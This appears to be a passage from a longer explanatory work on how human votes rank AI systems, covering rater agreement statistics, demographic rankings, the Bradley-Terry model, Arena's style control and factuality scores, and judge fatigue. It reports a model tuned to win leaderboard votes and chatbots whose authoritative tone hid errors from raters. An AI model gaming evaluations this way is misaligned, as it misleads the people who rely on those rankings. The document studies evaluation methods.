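Whether selection is a fault depends on what the contest is for. Choosing well is part of a songwriter's craft, so selection belongs in a contest for teams of people and machines. But a winning song chosen this way is misleading evidence of what the AI typically produces.

### Whether novelty counts

Contests for speech and gesture reward resemblance to people, so a strange but beautiful voice would lose marks for naturalness. The style question in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also rewards imitation. The first AI Song Contest rewarded both novelty and imitation, which conflict, with three points for originality and three for "Eurovisionness". In 2021 the organisers dropped the Eurovision question and asked voters how much they liked the song, how original it was and whether they would recommend it to a friend.

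Pairwise voting measures novelty poorly unless the organisers ask about it. A visitor comparing two songs can't know that one of the systems gives everybody nearly the same tune, and may choose that tune because it is pleasant. GDMC's judges are more likely to notice such repetition because they walk through several settlements by the same program before marking it.

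## Rater disagreement and the case for several rankings

When the jury and the public disagreed about songs in the AI Song Contest, the organisers added their scores together. Whether that is sensible depends on why the judges disagreed. If they made random mistakes, more votes will average these out. If they understood the question differently, the organisers should reword it. But if they want different things, more votes won't resolve the disagreement, and readers of a single ranking can't tell whose preferences it reflects.

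These causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in consistently different ways.

### What judges disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of judgements about chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four judges compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five judges marked each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the marks into preferences. Judges disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

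The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table lists every cause that reached 10% in either collection.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request that could mean several things | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
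| How much technical knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than judges' mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Almost any two answers differ in length, so researchers who look for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, and the text doesn't show when a judge clicked the wrong button. The last row of the table counts flawed answers, so it doesn't measure how often judges were careless. The list is still useful to organisers, who could prevent some of these disagreements by telling judges how much detail the user wanted.

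### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa corrects the percentage of cases in which two judges agree for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, look at the same 100 pairs of Minecraft houses and say whether the left or the right one is better. Kappa, a measure of their agreement, would be 1 if they agreed on every pair and 0 if they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

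| | Ben: left | Ben: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: left | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ana: right | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 of the 100 pairs. If they had chosen at random but kept the same totals, both would have said "left" 50% × 60% = 30% of the time and both would have said "right" 50% × 40% = 20% of the time, so they would have agreed on 50% of the pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

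Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha pools everyone's answers to find the expected disagreement. Ana and Ben gave 110 lefts and 90 rights between them, and two answers drawn at random from that pool would differ 49.7% of the time. They actually differed 30% of the time, so alpha is also about 0.4. Alpha's advantage is that it can handle any number of judges, including judges who saw only some of the items, and can count a small difference on a scale as less disagreement than a large one. Measuring agreement among BASALT's 65 workers would require alpha, because each worker judged a different selection of videos.

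Both measures are sensitive to lopsided contests, where chance agreement is high. If Ana and Ben each picked the same strong entrant 90% of the time and agreed on 80 pairs out of 100, kappa would fall just below zero even though they agreed more often than before. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) recommends publishing a confidence interval and the pattern of disagreements with the figure.

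In Zhang and colleagues' two collections, a version of kappa that penalises wide gaps more heavily was 0.27 and 0.39. These low figures don't show what caused the disagreement. Ana and Ben's kappa of 0.4 could arise if they wanted exactly the same kind of house and each clicked on the wrong one 18% of the time. Or Ana might have taken "better" to mean sturdier and Ben taken it to mean prettier, and the sturdier house was the uglier one in 30 pairs. Or they might both be judging looks, with Ana preferring stone and Ben wood.

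### Asking the same judge twice

Organisers can learn more about why judges disagree by showing them some of the same pairs again later. A judge who makes random slips will contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict another judge with the same tastes. If judges agree with themselves much more than with one another, slips can't fully explain the disagreement.

Judges can be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% where they had first called one answer much better and falling to 59% where they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, and ten people are a small sample. But if the experts in OpenAI's GDPval were this inconsistent, that alone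 would explain why they agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Sometimes a judge has no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a judge who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They also found that such inconsistency doesn't always average out. In one dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, the more consistent half of the judges gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the least consistent judges changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent judges may still have been wrong, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Because a rule for removing unreliable judges can change the result, organisers should fix the rule before they see the votes.

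Organisers can test for inattention separately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked judges to rate how similar two answers were, and included some pairs of identical answers. Judges gave these the top mark 46 times out of 48, so they were clearly paying attention. Yet the correlation between judges' marks was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.69 for similarity of form. The judges were probably less sure what it takes for two answers to mean the same thing.

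Repeating a question won't reveal that judges interpret it differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues explain, one judge may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive, and both will answer consistently. Organisers have to ask judges how they understood the question, or reword it and see whether the judges disagree less. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, clearer guidelines somewhat reduced disagreement among translation judges, so part of the disagreement had come from the instructions. If judges give stable answers to a clear question and still disagree, they probably want different things.

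### Whose preferences a ranking follows

The French government runs a public arena called compar:IA. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) warns that the arena's ranking depends on who votes and what they ask, and describes it as indicative, not definitive. Other researchers have recruited people whose backgrounds they know to find out how much the choice of voters matters.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study of this kind. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants talked to chatbots about subjects of their choice and rated up to four opening answers on a sliding scale. The study covered 21 chatbots, all long out of date. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven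 places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa.

Some of this was chance, because rankings from random panels of 100 people also varied a lot. The researchers steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement, so PRISM probably overstates how much people differ about everyday requests.

In a simulation by Kirk and colleagues, panels of 100 white Americans picked chatbots that suited the American population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative panels, but suited non-white Americans less well. An organiser who looked only at the average would have missed this difference. Kirk and colleagues also stress that no chatbot was the majority's choice. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of coming first when a participant compared it with three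 others. This is weaker evidence of disagreement, because a chatbot with 45% of first choices could still beat each of the others head to head.

HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment company Prolific, covers more ordinary conversations. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, report on 23,404 paid participants in the US and the UK. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns, then chose between them overall and on four qualities. To rank 28 chatbots, the researchers recruited 22 groups of similar size, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics.

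Rankings varied most by age. On average, a chatbot's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 for each chatbot, so some of these shifts must be noise, but noise doesn't easily explain why age matters about twice as much as ethnicity. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own subjects. If older people ask about different things, a chatbot may rank lower among them because it handles those subjects badly, even if young and old have the same taste in answers. Which explanation is right matters to a developer who wants to improve the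 chatbot, even if it doesn't matter to a company with older customers.

The HUMAINE leaderboard had grown to 54 chatbots by July 2026 (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had an average rank of 24 in the American groups and 27 in the British ones. That gap means little, because a new chatbot's first 1,100 or so comparisons can only narrow its rank to a range of several places. Fewer than 3% of the conversations asked for technical help, so the rankings mostly reflect what the general public likes in everyday conversation, and a software company would need different evidence.

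### Differences by language on Arena

The votes that Arena releases don't include voters' age or country, so researchers have grouped voters by the language of their prompts. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that English speakers often preferred one model in a pair while Chinese, Polish or Russian speakers preferred the other. For the five most disputed pairs, two language groups drawn at random, in proportion to their size, favoured opposite models 42–47% of the time, though the typical pair must be less divided.

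*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models, 72% of the votes that picked a winner cancel out, because another voter preferred the other model in the same pair. This much cancellation can happen even if all the voters have the same tastes and sometimes make mistakes. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, then 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72 out of 100.

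Moondra and colleagues also found that five rankings, fitted to groups of votes such as those in one language, could together account for 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. This test is too easy because each vote has to match only one of the five. Two rankings in opposite orders could account for every vote. The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to build them, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. Language probably matters on Arena, but Khalaf and colleagues' study is better evidence because they also tested their conclusions on votes held back from the analysis.

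Individual rankings are even harder to trust. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings for 115 active Arena users had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Many of the same users' rankings matched the overall one much better under Elo. Such a large difference between two methods applied to the same votes suggests that the individual rankings are mostly noise, so the low correlation is weak evidence that the public leaderboard is useless to the typical user.

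### How the Bradley-Terry model combines groups

When groups of judges want different things, the Bradley-Terry model still gives each entrant one strength. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting order follows the Borda count. If every pair meets equally often and there are enough votes, the model ranks each entrant by the share of judges who prefer it to another entrant, averaged over all the others.

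A stronger entrant has a better expected result against every opponent. Expected and actual wins match in the fitted model, so the stronger entrant also has more wins in total. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by total wins, whatever mixture of judges produced those wins.

The result can be odd. Suppose 60% of judges rank three entrants A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often judges prefer each row's entrant to each column's.

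| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average and comes first, although 60% of judges prefer A to B. The fitted model puts B about 53 points ahead of A and so predicts that 58% of judges will prefer B, when only 40% do. If the organisers remove C, only the contest between A and B remains, so A comes first without any judge changing their mind.

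B has a reasonable case, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of judges rank A last. Organizers who want an entry that everyone can accept might prefer B. A result that depends on whether C takes part is harder to defend, since C loses to both of the others. Competitors can also exploit this dependence by adding entrants.

Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Those answers slightly annoy the majority and greatly help the minority, but each vote counts the same. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone.

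If judges differ only through random errors of the same kind for every entrant, the pooled ranking orders entrants by their average benefit. Organisers can therefore safely pool votes when disagreement comes from such errors, but not when judges want different things.

### Group rankings, weights and sets of winners

The most direct remedy is to publish a ranking for each group. The main drawback is that 22 rankings need many more votes than one does. Organisers also have to choose the groups, and age or country may not be the best choice. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, judges disagreed most often about length and detail, so separate rankings for people who want brief answers and people who want thorough ones might be more useful than rankings by age.

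Organisers who want a single figure can weight the votes to match a known population. Suppose 80% of an arena's voters are under 35, compared with 30% of the population it is meant to represent, and an entrant wins 70% of comparisons among under-35s and 40% among everyone else. Its win rate is 64% in the raw votes, but with population weights it is 30% × 70% + 70% × 40% = 49%, so it loses slightly more often than it wins. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group. The older people who visit a chatbot arena may have unusual tastes for their age, and giving their votes more weight amplifies those tastes.

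HUMAINE combines weighting with a model in which an entrant's strength depends on the judge. On a logarithmic scale,

strength for this judge = overall strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The model estimates all the adjustments together and keeps them close to zero unless the votes clearly support larger ones, so a few odd votes can't greatly change a group's ranking. Petrova and colleagues produce the main leaderboard by averaging the adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census. The formula assumes that the three effects add up, so it would miss a preference that young conservatives hold but that neither young people nor conservatives generally share.

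Researchers can also estimate the habits of individual judges. In a case study from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), lasting differences between judges explained more of the disagreement than difficult items did. To estimate these differences, organisers need many judgements from each person, which BASALT's busiest workers supplied but most Arena visitors don't.

Khalaf and colleagues would replace the ranking with a set of winners. They look for a lottery that picks an entrant at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival would beat the pick more than half the time on average. Their version protects the group that such a lottery would serve worst. When they pooled all the Arena votes, the ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they protected every language group, the lottery divided its picks among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus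 4. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly produce a leaderboard.

### The need for one order

That is a drawback for people who have to make one decision. A company may want to license a single chatbot for all its staff, and a contest with one first prize can't award it to a set of four. Fleisig and colleagues note that single rankings also influence funding and developers' revenue, so people would probably keep making them even if organisers stopped. Publishing many rankings also gives companies more first places to advertise. With 22 groups, a mediocre chatbot has a fair chance of coming first in one of them by luck.

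Someone does have to combine the groups' results, but it doesn't follow that the combination should depend on who happened to vote. A buyer who knows who will use the chatbot can weight the results to match. Contest organisers don't have one set of users in mind, so they have to decide how much each group should count, and they should announce this before the voting. Otherwise they could choose the weights to suit a favourite. In the 2025 AI Song Contest, for example, a small change to the weights would have made Nikki the winner.

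The choice of weights often won't affect the winner. In Petrova and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions, and they estimated a 95.6% chance that it was the best entrant overall. Buyers most need separate rankings for entrants like Magistral Medium, which ranged from first to tenth across the age groups.

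## Whether votes reward quality or presentation

Separate rankings and weights can't correct a bias that every group of voters shares. Critics of public voting say people prefer long, confident, neatly formatted answers to correct ones. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do better. If that is true, a developer can raise a chatbot's ranking by changing the style of its answers without making them more accurate.

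Arena defends rewarding style as "not an incorrect thing to do", because it considers clear communication essential in a chatbot. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in one dense paragraph, and a complete explanation is usually longer than a poor one. The French arena's operators say in *compar:IA* that a bias towards style is hard to separate from genuine preference. The two sides agree that presentation wins votes but disagree about whether those votes are mistakes.

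### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

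Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised entrants. But Arena said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena then tested the released version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Arena's current policy is to list only models generally available to the public.

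Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. One critic, the data-labelling company Surge AI, says that when someone asked it the time, the model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but no answer.

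A drop of 30 places is strong evidence that tuning a chatbot for voters raises its rank. It is weaker evidence that the voters were wrong, since the two versions may have differed in more than tone and outsiders couldn't test the experimental one on anything else. Luck may also have raised the experimental version's rank, because Meta tested at least 27 private variants before the launch, according to The Decoder.

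### Style control

Arena tries to separate style from substance with style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced it in August 2024. The method multiplies the usual Bradley-Terry odds, the ratio of the two strengths, by a factor that depends on how the two answers look:

odds that A beats B = (a / b) × e^(w₁ × length + w₂ × headings + w₃ × bold + w₄ × lists)

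Each word in the formula stands for a difference between the two answers, and each w is a weight that measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. The length difference is A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Arena estimates the strengths and the weights together from all the votes.

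Suppose A typically writes three times as much as B, which is a length difference of 0.5. A wins 60% of their battles, or odds of 1.5. If a length difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.5 across all the votes, the model gives A and B equal strengths and attributes A's whole lead to length. Length and strength can be separated because each entrant's answers vary in length. If entrants win more often on the prompts where they write more than usual, the model puts more weight on length.

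Length mattered far more than the other three features. With style control on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later changed the ranking formula to also correct for emojis and tone. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Correcting for tone takes away some of the credit for insults that did what the user asked.

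In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to remove an advantage that the answer on the left had in some battles, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. That correction is easy to defend, since the side of the screen has nothing to do with how good an answer is. Correcting for length is harder to defend, because a chatbot that works through a problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Style control can't separate the effect of the reasoning on votes from the effect of the length, so it may remove merit along with bias.

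Style control also adjusts only for the features it measures, such as headings, bold text and lists. A short, confident, false statement has none of these, so style control doesn't correct for the votes it wins.

### Whether the corrected ranking is better

compar:IA also uses style control, and on some models the effect is enormous. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded these positions on its live leaderboard in July 2026:

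| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The first two rows look like a successful correction to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the better model. The last row does not look like one, because Gemini 3.1 Pro fell even further behind Flash Lite, the lighter Gemini model.

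Zilinskas and colleagues also analysed 137,293 French votes that picked a winner. After controlling for the models and other features of style, they found that a typical difference in the amount of bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, enough to turn a 50% chance between two equal models into about 53%. Length had a slightly smaller effect, and variety of vocabulary had a larger one. Even so, correcting for all the features together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

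Comparisons with tests that don't depend on votes show no sign that correcting for style makes the ranking more accurate. If style were pure bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to those tests, but correcting for formatting slightly lowered its agreement with all seven capability benchmarks used. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and to 0.64 after correcting for length and language as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and benchmarks full of hard science and coding problems are an imperfect test of everyday chat in French. The comparison with the Epoch index also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved most.

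A much smaller study, *RSI Arena* (2026), had similar results. Style control shrank the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208, but barely changed the correlation between human ratings and benchmark progress, which went from 0.73 to 0.72. The corrected ratings still correlated with answer length at 0.72. Either the correction missed much of the effect of length, or the models that wrote longer answers really were better.

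Some of the French results support the view that voters reward formatting because it is useful. Code blocks helped answers to coding requests and hurt answers to writing requests. More worryingly, bold text had about five times as large an effect on votes cast after a single question as on votes cast later in a conversation, and nearly nine in ten votes came after a single question. Voters who had seen more of the two chatbots may have relied less on appearances, but those who chose to keep talking may also have been different people with different questions.

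An experiment that showed voters the same answer with and without formatting could settle much of this. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in 2026, and in the meantime they recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much an entrant's place depends on style.

### Confidence and missed errors

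Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an experiment of this kind on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They secretly instructed chatbots to sound either cautious or authoritative, then asked paid crowd workers to mark factual errors in the answers. They told the workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

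| Chatbot's instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which had the most by the researchers' count. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. They also knew what they were testing, which may have biased their counts. But the crowd's figure for authoritative answers is less than a tenth of the researchers' figure, and that gap is far too large to be explained by chance or bias.

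Judges who notice errors may still give them little weight. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark errors and another give the same answers an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Judges also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

The chatbots in these experiments, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are long obsolete. Judges still face the same problem, because they can tell in a moment that an answer sounds confident but need several minutes to check whether it is right.

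Expert judges do better, but how much better is unclear. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' votes on medical answers. In 5,168 comparisons, the voting clinician also marked both answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Only 2.1% of votes went to the answer the clinician had marked as less accurate, and 4.0% to the one marked as more harmful. However, in 39% of votes the winner was no more accurate than the loser, and in 46% it was no safer. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

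That seems too harsh on the clinicians. If two answers are equally accurate, a judge has to choose on some other ground, and clarity is a reasonable one. But the 2.1% figure is probably too low. A clinician who believes a confident mistake will vote for that answer and also mark it as accurate, so the data won't show a conflict between the two. A fairer test would have a second clinician mark the answers for accuracy without knowing the vote.

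### Surge AI's audit

Surge AI, the harshest critic of Arena's voters, says it examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells expert labelling, so it profits if AI companies stop trusting free public votes.

It gives two examples. In one, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In the other, a user preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who trusted that answer and swapped pans would have either nearly twice as much batter as the pan could take or only about half as much as it needed.

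These are real mistakes, and they match what Hosking and colleagues found. Surge also calls the 52% of votes it disagreed with "wrong", but disagreeing with someone's choice between two wedding toasts isn't the same as catching an error. If each vote were a straight choice between two answers, random choices would have disagreed with the voters 50% of the time. Taken literally, Surge's result means that the votes carry no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with LMSYS's test, in which experts usually agreed with the crowd, even allowing for the uneven pairs. Surge may have picked a harder set of votes, or counted draws as disagreements. Without knowing which, readers can conclude from the audit that voters sometimes reward false answers, but not how often.

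### Arena's factuality scores

Arena began measuring this itself on 14 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. It breaks each answer from randomly chosen battles into separate claims. It keeps the claims that someone could check on the web, such as the default setting of a piece of software, and drops opinions and details of invented stories. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims it has already verified.

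The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a clearer win. When only one answer makes checkable claims, it draws if they are true overall and loses if they are false, so a chatbot never loses on factuality by making no claims. Arena then fits a single Bradley-Terry ranking to the factuality results and the human votes, weighted 25% and 75% by default. Readers see the ordinary ranking unless they switch to this one.

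By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 1.3 million claims from its text battles, and 87% were true. The average answer contained five claims. If false claims were scattered at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because false claims are likely to cluster in the worse answers, but voters clearly see false claims often.

Across models, the correlation between human preference and factuality was positive but weak. As Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's and Grok models tended to rise or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. This is better evidence for the critics' charge than Surge's audit is, because it draws on about 130,000 battles and its method is described. It still doesn't prove that voters ignore the truth, because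 even careful voters will mostly choose on other grounds if the models are similarly truthful.

Factuality scores avoid the main fault of style control, which treats length and formatting as warning signs. An answer loses credit only for false claims, whatever its length or formatting. But because the score is an average, a crucial claim counts no more than a trivial one. If the answer about cake pans had added nine true remarks about baking to its one false claim, 90% of its claims would have been true. A developer could raise a chatbot's score by padding its answers with safe facts, and voters already tend to like longer answers.

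### Prompts that voters can and can't check

Votes are most reliable when users can easily see that a bad answer fails. Someone who asks for a small program can run it, and code that crashes won't win many votes, even if the answer is well formatted. Caoui, an economist who built a statistical model of Arena's users, attributes 61% of the average user's gain from better chatbots to improvements in intelligence. For coding, the figure is 71%.

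Votes also work well for prompts that ask for a toast or a film recommendation, because there is no hidden fact for the voter to miss and presentation is a large part of what the person wanted. For these prompts, uncorrected votes are a better guide to what voters like than style-controlled votes, and style control risks removing some of what they asked for.

Voters often ask a question because they don't know the right answer, so they may be unable to tell whether a response is correct. In the French data, bold text had its strongest association with winning in politics and government (64% higher odds), followed by law (44%) and health (36%), compared with 15% in education. Arena found that models' claims were least accurate on legal and government tasks. Voters may rely on presentation when they can't judge the content, but the evidence is mixed. The figure for the arts was 35%, almost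 the same as for health, and the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise.

On these questions, extra votes don't help, and style control can account for errors only to the extent that an answer's appearance predicts them. Organisers who want the ranking to reflect accuracy have to check the claims.

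## Tired judges and the use of machine judges

Checking claims takes effort, and a judge may check the fiftieth pair less carefully than the first. A tired judge might call more draws, choose faster, rely on length or formatting, or become stricter without noticing.

Tired judges who choose at random only shrink the gaps between entrants, as careless voters do on Arena. If judges picked at random on a fifth of all pairs, a 100-point lead would become about 79 points. But tired judges who judge by formatting instead can change the order of the entrants.

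### Fatigue, carelessness and order effects

A tired judge starts well and gets worse, while a careless one judges poorly from the start. Order effects are a separate problem, because even a fresh and careful judge may favour whichever attempt comes first or last.

The best-known example of an order effect in judging comes from the Queen Elisabeth classical music competition, where pianists perform in a randomly drawn order. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and Van Ours) found that this order correlated with the results across eleven competitions. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) found that running order also influenced expert judges at the New Wave song contest, with weaker evidence for Eurovision. Tiredness may contribute, but so may having nobody to compare the first performer with.

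Order matters less when people compare two chatbot answers side by side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in how often people preferred each position. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing judges the same pair twice, with the order reversed, to find those who choose by position. Fatigue is harder to detect because that requires a record of the same person's early and late answers.

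### What changes over a session

The closest evidence comes from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), in which 94 paid Americans each rated 20 pairs of chatbot answers, as either text or speech. Participants got faster over the session, especially with text, but their average ratings stayed level. They rated the second answer in each pair slightly higher throughout. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that participants became more efficient rather than less diligent. That is plausible for sessions of this length (roughly 26 minutes for text and 45 for speech), but a level average doesn't prove it, because someone who starts clicking at random can keep the same average.

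Speeding up is a poor sign of fatigue on its own, because judges also get faster as they learn the task. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. They spent 31.7 seconds on the first pair and 13.2 on the fifteenth, which the study attributes to learning. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) could separate learning from fatigue because its task, spotting fake social media profiles, had right answers. Experts and crowd workers both sped up, but only the crowd workers became less accurate.

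A judge's accuracy can drop suddenly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs, then became much less accurate. The researchers picked this person as a striking case, so the example doesn't show how common such drops are.

Agreement between judges can fall a long way over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled seven batches of 500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they were working without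 paying much attention.

But the later batches coincided with exams, and the students spread their work over more days. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this gap in time the main predictor of disagreement. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together, which would have inflated the early agreement.

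A judge's standards can shift between days even if they hold steady within one. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled sentences from research papers, marking among other things whether each sentence was annoying. One of them found 5.6% of recent sentences annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but the rate was flat within each batch. Scores can also depend on what the judge has just seen. A person who scored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that several very subjective texts in a row led them to score the next one lower.

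There is no direct evidence from AI contests on how tiredness affects judging, including whether tired judges call more draws. The usual preference datasets can't supply it because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), they rarely record how long judges had been working, what breaks they took or how heavy their workload was. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions push many judges' preferences in the same direction, so averaging would not remove the effect.

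The risk of fatigue must differ greatly between contests. Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, so few of them can have grown tired from voting. BASALT's busiest worker gave about 300 answers, which would take about 27 hours of watching Minecraft at the average pace.

### Long agent transcripts

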